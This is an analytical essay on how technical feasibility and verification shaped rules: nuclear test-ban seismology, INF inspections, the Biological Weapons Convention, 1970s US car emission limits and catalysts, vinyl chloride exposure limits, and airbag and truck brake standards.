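In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which it considered the lowest level it could adequately police. Magnitude is logarithmic, so each whole step means ground motion ten times as large. Seismologists convert magnitude into explosive power with a formula fitted to blasts of known size: m = a + b log₁₀ Y, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton blast, and it depends on the local geology. A blast in loose sediment gives a signal only one-fourteenth as large as the same blast in granite.

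| Test site and date of formula | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, about 1960 | m = 3.9 + 0.67 log₁₀ Y | about 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, 1981 | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y | about 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet site, Kazakhstan, 1992 | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y | about 2.5 kilotons |

For the Soviet site, 4.75 minus 4.45 leaves 0.30, and dividing by 0.75 gives a logarithm of 0.4, or a yield of 2.5 kilotons. The proposed limit would have been nearly eight times as strict there as the Americans who proposed it believed. Officials can limit a rule to what is achievable only if they know what that is, and in 1960 they were badly wrong about it.

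Most of the American errors made monitoring look harder than it was. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that new tests in Nevada had raised the expected threshold of Penney's network from 5 kilotons to about 20, but only two of those tests had produced enough data to evaluate the network. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

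Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation suggested that a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a cavern so large that the rock around it would spring back instead of deforming permanently. He calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of as much as 300. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. An American panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner estimated that muffling would make a bomb look about ten times smaller, and experiments with chemical explosives confirmed the effect but suggested a factor below 300. Digging such a cavern is difficult, though. In 1962 American researchers planned one for a blast of only 0.1 kilotons and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it.

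### Eight to ten inspections, or two to three

As the data improved, the United States asked for fewer inspections. In 1960 it wanted to inspect about 30 percent of unidentified events, which it thought would mean 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. By 1962 seismologists had found that earlier counts of larger Soviet earthquakes, extrapolated from records of 1932 and 1936, were about two and a half times too high. They now expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more. That winter President Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 inspections and Khrushchev offered 2 to 3. They did not agree on a number, and in July 1963 their governments and Britain agreed instead on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left underground tests legal.

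Historians often argue that disagreement over inspections, not the state of seismology, was decisive in 1963. The numbers support this view fairly well. By then, the American formula of 1960 would have given 3 to 5 inspections (thirty percent of 10 to 15 events), close to Khrushchev's figure. The comparison is rough, because the Americans had since dropped the 4.75 threshold, and a ban on all tests would have left smaller events to explain. The Soviet number did not come from seismology either. Soviet negotiators had proposed three inspections by early 1961, later rejected all inspections as a cover for spying, and then returned to two or three. Even if the leaders had agreed on a number, Kennedy apparently lacked the two-thirds Senate majority he needed.

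But the two explanations overlap. The Americans wanted inspections because they could not identify every seismic event, and Richards and Zavales think the perceived weakness of seismology did much to prevent a full ban. If negotiators had known about the surface-wave method, very few events would have remained unidentified, and the case for inspections would have been weaker. The method would not have reassured people who feared muffled tests, though. Romney told Congress in March 1963 that muffling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200. The dispute over inspections was probably the immediate cause of the failure to agree a full ban, and mistaken estimates of what seismographs could do helped prolong that dispute.

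The rules that the three powers did accept only partly fit the enforcement version of the feasibility argument. The 1963 treaty covered the places where tests were easiest to detect, but it also covered space, where an American panel had found detection difficult the year before. The treaty did not provide for checking, so each country relied on its own instruments. The United States launched its first satellites designed to detect tests just after the signing, according to *Vela*, a page by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The three powers had also stopped testing in late 1958 without an agreed control system, and that pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union openly ended it.

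### What Vela Uniform paid for

The Berkner panel also recommended a large research effort, and in September 1959 the US Defense Department began Project Vela, whose seismological branch was called Vela Uniform. *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper written during the Geneva talks, explained the policy behind the project, which was that the United States would sign a test ban only if it came with an effective control system.

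Until then, American seismology had received about 0.7 million dollars a year in national support. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology under the new programme at 202 million dollars by 1970, which is nearly thirty times as much per year.

About 9 million dollars went towards a worldwide network of 123 seismograph stations, and American and foreign institutions contributed roughly as much again. The National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network* notes that the network's planners chose reliable instruments that needed no extensive development. The advance was that every station recorded in the same calibrated way, so seismologists could compare recordings of the same signal from different countries.

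In 1958, Western experts estimated that existing stations could identify 90 percent of seismic events only at yields of about 20 kilotons or more. With the new network and the surface-wave method, seismologists could routinely identify events down to magnitude 4.5. Under later formulas, that magnitude corresponds to about 5 kilotons in Nevada and a little over 1 kiloton at the Soviet site. The network would have needed more stations, however, to detect events reliably in Eurasia. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

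Vela is an awkward example for anyone arguing that research should come before rules, because the negotiations came first and prompted the research. Most of the improvement in seismology then came from monitoring underground tests, which the 1963 treaty still allowed. Countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over three decades. Better seismology was not sufficient for a comprehensive treaty, which governments adopted more than 25 years after the instruments were good enough.

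Most of the necessary monitoring equipment was available in 1958, and the negotiators' larger problem may have been that they did not know how well it would work. Richards and Zavales estimate that Penney's network, which nobody built, would have monitored seismic events worldwide down to about magnitude 3, with roughly ten times the sensitivity the Americans then wanted. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since analysts in 1960 could not have interpreted the recordings as well as their successors.

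Research funding also fell once the political need had faded. The Defense Department began to withdraw from the seismograph network in 1967, and by the mid-1970s technicians had not visited three-quarters of the stations for five years. The Pentagon research agency's seismology budget fell from 31 million dollars in 1970 to 8 million in 1979, even though governments briefly reconsidered a full test ban in the late 1970s.

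### From 150 kilotons to zero

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they had no agreed way to measure each other's explosions accurately. By the 1992 formula, a 150-kiloton blast at the Soviet site has a magnitude of about 6.1. For that magnitude, the Nevada formula would give a yield of about 470 kilotons, roughly three times the limit. American analysts corrected for the difference in geology but disagreed about the size of the correction, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

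Better measurement resolved this dispute. Specialists from each country measured a blast at the other's test site by timing how quickly the explosion crushed a cable. The results led to additional verification measures, and the United States ratified the treaty in December 1990, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty* (2020). Both governments had said since the 1970s that they would respect the limit, so they did not need the technique to adopt it. American ratification does seem to have depended on the technique, although relations between the two countries had also improved greatly by then.

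The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and both countries had stopped testing. *30 years later* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) describes how negotiators in Geneva failed to reach consensus, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote. The treaty, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion", however small, although no seismograph can verify a limit of zero.

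Governments came to accept imperfect checking of arms treaties. President Truman had called for "foolproof" measures in 1950. From 1969, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987), American negotiators required only "adequate" verification, which meant being able to detect violations and respond to them before they became militarily significant. Better instruments cannot settle how much cheating would matter, because that is partly a political judgement.

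The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999. It needed 67 votes in favour and received 48, only four of them from Republicans, with 51 against. Opponents argued that small or muffled tests could escape detection. They also argued that the United States might one day have to test its ageing weapons to be sure they worked, an objection that better monitoring could not resolve.

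The treaty is still not in force. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, including only 35 of the 44 required from named countries. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Work on the monitoring network began in 1997, after the treaty was adopted, and more than 90 percent of the 337 planned facilities are now running.

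The treaty's monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reported that a senior American official accused China in February 2026 of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020. A station had recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart that day. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's monitoring organisation, said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from those data alone, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Another American official alleged that China had muffled the blast in a cavern. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found no sign of a test. The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but only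 once it is in force.

The United States had insisted on a control system for almost forty years, so it probably would not have signed the test ban treaty in 1996 without seismology. Seismology has not been enough to bring the treaty into force. Yet the main nuclear powers have not openly tested since 1996, so a rule without full legal force or complete verification has held up fairly well, though it may not continue to. In late 2025 President Trump ordered the start of nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests.

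### Watching a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a better example of research that came before a treaty. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to keep making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked much like the banned SS-20, at a factory in Votkinsk. Satellite images could not show what was inside a closed railcar, so the treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the factory and check what came out of it. Soviet inspectors had the same right at a plant in Utah.

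The US military began studying the problem years earlier. *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, came from a 1983 contract. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a system for counting missiles as they left a factory. Toivanen's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, a case study of the treaty, finds that specialists had developed its verification methods before negotiators raised the subject. Toivanen concludes that this preparation had an important effect, but "only after a period of latency", once political changes had given diplomats a use for it.

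Most of the equipment was simple. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* reported in 1988 that the first American inspectors took tape measures, flashlights, scales and cameras. At Votkinsk they patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter and worked in shifts to check every vehicle that left, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The access was new, because neither country had ever let foreigners watch its weapons plants around the clock.

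The one technically demanding device was CargoScan, an enormous X-ray machine that could show what kind of missile a railcar held. It began working only at the end of March 1990, almost two years after the treaty came into force. Earlier that month, a missile left Votkinsk during an argument about whether the machine was ready, which The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes as a rare low point. So governments could adopt the rule, and inspectors could start enforcing it, without the treaty's most advanced technique.

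Some kind of inspection was probably necessary, because the United States insisted on it. But the Soviet Union also needed a reason to give up its missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) attributes the treaty partly to the new American missiles in Europe, which could have hit command posts in Moscow without warning. Toivanen's evidence shows that preparation made a workable method available when it was wanted. It is less clear how long negotiators would have taken to devise gate inspections without that preparation, since little of the method depended on new equipment.

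Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, the two sides had no agreed procedure for demanding an inspection. *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes this gap as a serious weakness. The United States withdrew, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019. Inspectors might have established whether the missile broke the treaty, but they could not have forced Russia to scrap it.

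### A ban with no means of checking

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors or monitoring organisation. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A Soviet official who considered cheating therefore faced a low chance of detection and almost no penalty.

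Governments adopted the Biological Weapons Convention knowing that they could not verify compliance, which counts against the political version of the thesis. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. It saw little military value in them and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it could tolerate the risk that others would cheat.

The Soviet Union's conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention supports the enforcement version of the feasibility argument. After signing the convention, it greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it through the nominally civilian organisation Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years outsiders could not prove otherwise. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik,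 the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British specialists visited several sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, but their hosts denied any weapons work. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Without checking, countries that complied also found it hard to reassure others. The United States destroyed its stockpile, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated in 1992, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

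Research probably could not have supplied a good way to check compliance with the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Missiles are large enough for inspectors to count at a gate, but a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive. In 2001, after years of talks on an inspection system, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. If governments had waited in 1972 for a reliable way to verify the ban, they would probably still have no ban. They could adopt it without one, but they then had no dependable way to find out that the Soviet Union was breaking it.

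## Forcing new technology on industry, 1970 to 1981

The Clean Air Amendments, which became law on 31 December 1970, are the best-known counterexample to the feasibility thesis. They required carmakers to build cars that met new exhaust limits, although American officials did not know whether anyone could build one. Officials could at least check compliance by putting a new car on a test stand and measuring its exhaust, whereas arms inspectors had struggled because one government could not freely enter another's factories.

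From the 1975 model year, new cars could emit at most a tenth of the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide that the 1970 limits allowed. From 1976 they also had to emit 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models did. Because 1970 cars were already cleaner than those of a few years earlier, the cut was larger when compared with a car that had no controls, at about 95 percent for hydrocarbons and 96 percent for carbon monoxide. Companies could not sell a model that failed, and the law left them to find a device that would meet the limits.

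Earlier federal laws had tied limits on car emissions to what was feasible. The health secretary, unimpressed with the results, testified in 1967 that the state of the art tended to "meander along" until some regulation "took it by the hand and gave it a good pull". The D.C. Circuit quoted this remark in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the main court ruling on the new limits.

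### Where the 90 percent came from

The limits were based on the harm pollution causes. Greco reports that in June 1970 the health department concluded that city air should contain no more than 9 parts per million of carbon monoxide over eight hours. Chicago had recorded 44, so carbon monoxide there had to fall by about 80 percent. The safe level for nitrogen dioxide was 0.10 parts per million, and Los Angeles had reached 0.69, which meant a cut of about 86 percent. Because the number of vehicles was also growing by 12,000 a day, emissions per car had to fall by even more.

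Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, who led the work on the bill, told the Senate that Congress's job was to establish "what the public interest requires to protect the health of persons". He said that making technological or economic judgements was not the first responsibility of Congress, and that Congress should not be limited by what appeared feasible. He accepted that this might mean asking industries to do what seemed impossible at the time.

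Robert Griffin of Michigan, the only senator to oppose the limits vigorously, put the carmakers' case. He said the bill required, within 18 to 30 months, a breakthrough that 15 years of research had failed to produce, and that it gambled with an industry on which 14 million jobs depended. Lee Iacocca, then a senior Ford executive, warned that the bill could stop car production after 1 January 1975. Muskie answered that the industry had also told California in 1964 that it could not comply, and then had complied. The president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, however, argued in 1970 that buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, so government had to shape the market, as the historian Ann Johnson describes in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*.

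Congress was less indifferent to feasibility than Muskie's speech suggests. His subcommittee held no hearings on whether carmakers could meet the limits, and Griffin criticized it for that, but according to Greco it had concluded from other evidence that they could. Muskie also told Griffin that if the industry failed, it could come back to Congress. And the law let the head of the EPA suspend the limits for one year. To get a suspension, a company had to show that it had tried in good faith and that effective technology was not available. The delay also had to be essential to the public interest, and the EPA could not grant it if a National Academy of Sciences study had found that the technology existed. The Nixon administration wanted to turn the 1975 deadline into a "hopeful target" with unlimited one-year extensions. Congress refused, so after the first year only Congress could grant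 more time.

### A forecast in court

Five manufacturers applied for the extra year in spring 1972. The EPA gathered data on 500 test vehicles, using subpoenas where companies had not volunteered it. Only one vehicle met the 1975 limits for both pollutants, and none had run the 50,000 miles over which the law required cars to meet them. The EPA's first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, nevertheless refused the applications because he predicted that companies could comply by 1975.

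His staff made the prediction by multiplying a car's test emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear, which gave an estimate for 50,000 miles. They also adjusted for lead in the fuel, differences between prototypes and mass-produced cars, and one catalyst replacement. The choice of wear factor could decide whether a car passed. For example, a car that emitted 0.25 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would reach 0.375 grams with a factor of 1.5, which is within the limit of 0.41, but 0.425 grams with a factor of 1.7, which is over it.

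The National Academy of Sciences had found that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", though it thought the larger manufacturers might succeed under certain conditions. The carmakers went to court and argued that "available" had to mean technology that already existed when they applied. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in February 1973. Because engineers could keep improving a device during the two years before production, the EPA could count likely progress, provided it reasoned from known elements and did not engage in "crystal ball" inquiry.

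The court nevertheless sent the decision back, mainly because of what would happen if the forecast was wrong. If Ruckelshaus refused a delay and the technology was not ready, companies could not legally sell cars. An unnecessary delay would mean somewhat dirtier air for a year. The judges considered wrongly refusing a delay the worse mistake, so they wanted the EPA to be more certain that the technology would be ready before it refused one.

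The logic is that of a bet with unequal stakes. Let p be the probability that the technology will not arrive, D the damage from wrongly refusing a delay, and G the damage from wrongly granting one. Refusing costs p × D on average and granting costs (1 − p) × G, so refusing is better only when p is below G ÷ (D + G). If D is nineteen times G, officials must be at least 95 percent sure of the technology before they hold an industry to its deadline. (The court put no numbers on either.)

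The judges also saw a problem for the company furthest ahead, which they took to be Ford. If the EPA refused a delay but relaxed the limits at the last minute because General Motors or Chrysler could not comply, Ford would have paid for equipment that its rivals did not need. A limit that officials will probably relax therefore puts the firms that prepare for it at a disadvantage.

### California first

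By the time the EPA held new hearings in March 1973, the test results were much better. Ruckelshaus reported in his second decision that six of General Motors' latest test cars had completed 50,000 miles, after which three met the limits and two almost did (reprinted in U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973).

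Chrysler claimed that up to 40 percent of its catalysts had failed, but the companies defined failure broadly. EPA staff compared five melted or cracked Ford catalysts with fourteen that had not failed, and found no statistically significant difference in how well they worked. A Chrysler catalyst that had melted extensively still removed 70 percent of hydrocarbons and 90 percent of carbon monoxide. Chrysler had also run its test cars on cycles designed to overstress engine parts, so the parts broke about ten times as often as they would on ordinary roads.

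The companies' warnings about mass production were harder to dismiss. They would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year, and nobody had made this kind on such a scale. Ruckelshaus said he might have discounted these warnings if they had come only from carmakers, who had an obvious interest in a gloomy forecast. But two suppliers of catalyst parts said much the same, even though a delay would reduce their sales, and he gave their evidence weight for that reason.

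He concluded that models accounting for 66 percent of sales would almost certainly pass the certification tests, but was less sure about the rest. He also found that rotary, diesel and stratified-charge engines could meet the limits. A stratified-charge engine, which Honda was preparing to sell, burns a rich pocket of fuel to ignite a leaner mixture around it. Although it was possible to build a complying car in 1973, the industry could not switch to these engines in time to supply more than a fraction of the market, and it could not reliably have built ten million complying cars of any kind by 1975.

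In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the year's delay and set interim limits. Cars for California, about a tenth of national sales, could emit up to 0.9 grams of hydrocarbons and 9 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. He expected every conventional car sold there to need a catalyst to meet those limits. For the rest of the country he set limits of 1.5 and 15 grams, which he thought most models could meet without catalysts. Starting with California would let manufacturers learn to make catalysts on a smaller scale, and a production failure would not shut down the whole industry.

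### How the catalysts work

The 1975 converter, called an oxidation catalyst, was a container in the exhaust pipe filled with pellets or a honeycomb block coated with a thin layer of platinum and similar metals. As hot exhaust passed over the metal, carbon monoxide combined with oxygen to form carbon dioxide (2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂), and unburned hydrocarbons turned into carbon dioxide and water. Engineers supplied the extra oxygen this required with an air pump or by using less fuel in the mixture.

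Ruckelshaus expected even a mediocre catalyst to destroy about 80 percent of the carbon monoxide and 50 percent of the hydrocarbons. The 1974 limits allowed 28 grams of carbon monoxide and 3 grams of hydrocarbons. A car that barely met those limits would emit 5.6 and 1.5 grams with a mediocre catalyst. That would satisfy the interim national limits, but the limits Congress had written were 3.4 and 0.41 grams. To meet those, the catalyst would have to remove 88 percent of the carbon monoxide and 86 percent of the hydrocarbons for 50,000 miles.

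No catalyst could do that on ordinary petrol. Oil companies added a lead compound to stop the fuel from igniting too early in the engine, and the lead left deposits that stopped the catalyst's metal surface from working. The EPA therefore ordered larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974, so the limits on cars also changed what the oil industry sold. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that the emission controls of a 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than those of a 1973 car, including $57 for the catalyst. Ruckelshaus expected savings on maintenance to offset the higher price of unleaded petrol.

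Nitrogen oxides must instead lose oxygen to become harmless nitrogen. A three-way catalyst removes oxygen from some pollutants and adds it to others by letting them react together, for example nitric oxide with carbon monoxide (2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂). If the exhaust contains too much oxygen, the carbon monoxide reacts with that instead and the nitric oxide remains. If it contains too little, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons get through. The balance is right when the engine takes in about 14.7 kilograms of air for each kilogram of petrol.

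The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) explains how engineers held the ratio of air to fuel steady. A sensor measures oxygen in the exhaust, and a small computer continually adjusts the fuel supply in response. Volvo sold the first cars with such a system in California in the 1977 model year. With this feedback, a three-way catalyst can remove more than 90 percent of each of the three pollutants: hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. Johnson's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016) notes that nobody at the time expected the rules of the 1970s to lead to computers in cars.

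### Limits and equipment, by model year

In 1974 Congress moved the deadlines to 1977, and in 1975 the EPA granted another year because it feared that catalysts would fill city streets with sulphuric acid mist. Later tests found the danger to be much smaller. In 1977 Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two limits to 1981 (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, in *Innovation and Technology Policy*). It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0. The table's figures for the share of new cars with each type of equipment come from the National Research Council, which counts three-way catalysts together with fuel injection.

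| Model year | Hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides (grams per mile) | Oxidation catalyst | Three-way catalyst or fuel injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car without controls | 8.7, 87, 3.5 (emissions) | none | none |
| 1974 | 3.0, 28, 3.1 | none | none |
| 1975 | 1.5, 15, 3.1 | 80.7% | 2.4% |
| 1977 | 1.5, 15, 2.0 | 85.3% | 3.9% |
| 1980 | 0.41, 7.0, 2.0 | 94.4% | 4.6% |
| 1981 | 0.41, 3.4, 1.0 | 31.0% | 69.0% |

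The figures from 1974 on are limits for certification tests, and cars in ordinary use often exceeded them. When the health department tested cars on the road in late 1969, more than half failed the hydrocarbon or carbon monoxide limit then in force, even though the companies' prototypes had passed.

Four out of five new cars had an oxidation catalyst in 1975, although Ruckelshaus had set the national limits so that most would not need one. Fuel economy was probably part of the reason. The earlier controls changed how the engine burned fuel, which increased fuel consumption and made cars less pleasant to drive. Petrol had since become expensive, and a catalyst cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, so engineers could tune the engine for performance again. Once the companies had paid for the catalyst factories, they also had a commercial reason to use them.

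Carmakers met the hydrocarbon limit five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late. The original nitrogen oxide limit took much longer. Congress returned to a cut of that size only in 1990, when it ordered a 60 percent reduction by 1994, from 1.0 gram to 0.4. The hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide rules therefore did lead to the technology needed to meet them, though late. For nitrogen oxides, the government relaxed both the deadline and the limit, as the political version of the thesis would predict.

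### What already existed in 1970

The case counts less against the thesis the more of the technology companies already had. Houdry's converter dated from the 1950s, and California had approved three converters in 1964. Ford and the oil company Mobil began a joint research programme in 1967 that included work on catalysts. In January 1970 General Motors' president, Edward Cole, argued publicly that cars could use catalysts if oil companies removed lead from petrol.

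In the 1970 law, Congress in effect took an existing ten-year goal and halved the time allowed to meet it. According to Greco's figures, the health department had already proposed limits for 1980 of 0.25 grams of hydrocarbons and 4.7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, on the test it then used. The law's limits came to 0.29 and 3.7 grams on the same test.

However, nobody in 1970 had a catalyst that could last 50,000 miles on the road, a national supply of fuel that would not ruin it, or a factory that could make millions. Companies still had far to go in 1972, when the EPA's data showed that one vehicle in 500 complied. For the oxidation catalyst, the law mainly forced them to develop and mass-produce a known idea. The three-way catalyst, with its sensor and computer, was not for sale in 1970 and came closer to a new invention.

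The National Research Council defines technology forcing as covering techniques that are not yet in wide commercial use but have worked in experiments or pilot projects. A defender of the thesis could use this definition to argue that Congress demanded only what was achievable with effort, but that changes the claim, because no carmaker could have sold a range of cars that complied on the day the law passed. If "achievable" includes whatever companies manage to develop by the deadline, nobody can know before then whether a rule satisfies the thesis.

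The earlier research gives some support to the case for funding research first, because without it Congress would have had less reason to think the limits were achievable. But most American carmakers had left converters unused for years after California approved them, and the 1970 law gave them the reason to finish the work.

This example plainly counts against the legal version of the thesis, because the law was valid even though nobody could comply with it when it passed. The Supreme Court went further in *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976), where a power company said it could not meet Missouri's limits. According to Johnson, the justices accepted that states could set limits that were infeasible for a polluter if the states needed those limits to reach the national air quality standards.

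### Why General Motors believed the deadline

In the best-known account, *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005), Gerard and Lave argue that the success of the forcing depended on whether companies expected the government to enforce the rule. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment. According to a summary by Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), quoted in *Regulator credibility*, Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that the EPA would act, since Congress had left the agency few options. The EPA's main sanction was to stop a company from selling cars, and Chrysler could reasonably doubt that officials would do this to one of the country's largest employers.

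Having few options could also make the agency more credible. In an earlier study that Lee and colleagues discuss, Gerard and Lave compare the EPA with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which was trying to get airbags into cars at the same time. NHTSA could postpone its own rule, so carmakers had good reason to lobby it. The EPA could grant only a one-year delay, and carmakers who wanted longer had to persuade Congress. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, return to this comparison and argue that how officials carry out a technology-forcing policy strongly affects which technologies companies develop.

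The carmakers' actions before the 1973 decision are good evidence that they took the threat seriously. Ruckelshaus found that they had ordered plant and machinery while engineers were still changing the catalyst's design, and had skipped their usual trial runs so that they could fit catalysts to every 1975 car if they had to. Companies rarely spend money that way to meet a rule they expect to be dropped.

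Lee and colleagues think this account gives too little weight to the technology. It assumes that carmakers could have developed both catalysts and airbags in time, and does not examine how suppliers and carmakers had to work together on them. If airbags were the harder engineering problem, NHTSA's weaker position explains less of the difference. The two explanations are hard to separate with only two cases, but the suppliers clearly mattered. Ruckelshaus heard from catalyst makers as well as carmakers, and in his first decision he criticised carmakers for slowing progress by dealing with their suppliers at arm's length.

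The hearings also reduced the carmakers' control over what officials knew. California's regulators had depended on the devices companies chose to submit, but the EPA could demand test data from every manufacturer and supplier and compare the results. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, Vinsel treats the agency's assessments between 1972 and 1975 as a case of regulators producing knowledge for themselves and others. ITIF's conditions for innovation under regulation include sophisticated regulators, firms with money to spare, and little chance of escaping the rule by moving production. General Motors fit the second condition better than Chrysler did. The third was met because the limits applied to any car sold in the United States, so companies could not avoid them by building cars abroad.

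### One part per million

Companies complied much faster with a limit on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that workers at its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit from 500 parts per million to 50 in an emergency rule that April, and in October adopted a limit of 1 part per million, averaged over an eight-hour shift.

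The industry said it could not comply. A study for its trade association forecast that a shutdown of PVC production would cost the economy $65 billion to $90 billion and eliminate up to 2.2 million jobs, counting all the businesses that used the plastic. OSHA's own consultants also doubted that plants could reach 1 part per million through engineering alone.

The law under which OSHA acted required it to protect workers "to the extent feasible", so here the thesis was partly written into the statute. A federal appeals court still upheld the limit in 1975. It held that OSHA could require companies to develop new technology, and noted that the companies had also called the limit of 50 impossible, then made large improvements within weeks.

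Manufacturers sealed leaks and replaced the workers who scraped out reactors by hand with high-pressure water jets. They also learned to strip leftover vinyl chloride from the finished plastic, which let them reuse gas they had previously lost. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, found in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) that the industry had complied quickly and had spent roughly a quarter of the billion dollars or so that OSHA's consultants had predicted. The forecast wave of closures did not happen. The forecasters had priced the equipment available in 1974 and had not allowed for changes to the production process.

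The rule was somewhat less strict than a limit of 1 part per million implies. Where engineering could not yet bring the air down to that level, an employer had to get as close as it could and give workers respirators for the remaining exposure. A plant could therefore comply on the first day with equipment already on sale, but it remained under pressure to improve because it had to use every feasible control. The car limits had no similar provision, so postponing them was the only way to spare a company that fell short.

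### The dummy's neck and the truck's brakes

NHTSA's airbag rule ran into a measurement problem. In 1970 the agency ordered carmakers to protect people in the front seats, from July 1973, without those people having to fasten a belt or take any other action. In the test Lee and colleagues describe, a car carrying a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall would hit a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour, and the forces on the dummy could not exceed those that would cause certain injuries.

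In *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court accepted that NHTSA could require technology that companies had not yet fully developed. But the statute also required safety standards to be "objective", and the specification for the crash-test dummy did not meet that requirement. It left out details such as how far the neck should bend, so two laboratories could each build a dummy that met the specification, crash identical cars and get different results. A car could pass with the manufacturer's dummy and fail with the government's. The court suspended the requirement until NHTSA had specified the dummy properly.

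The court was satisfied that compliance was feasible, but the rule failed on verification feasibility. That flaw was fairly easy to fix, and NHTSA adopted a much more detailed dummy in 1973. But successive administrations postponed, withdrew and revived the rule, and airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. The problem with the dummy can explain a delay of a year or so, but the rest had more to do with political will.

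From 1975, NHTSA required heavy trucks to stop within a set distance without locking their wheels and skidding. Manufacturers met the test with electronic antilock systems, which sense when a wheel is about to lock and briefly release the brake. Many of these systems malfunctioned on the road. In *PACCAR v. NHTSA* (1978), another appeals court struck down the main requirements for trucks and trailers, and held that the agency could not enforce them again without convincing evidence that the systems were reliable in actual use.

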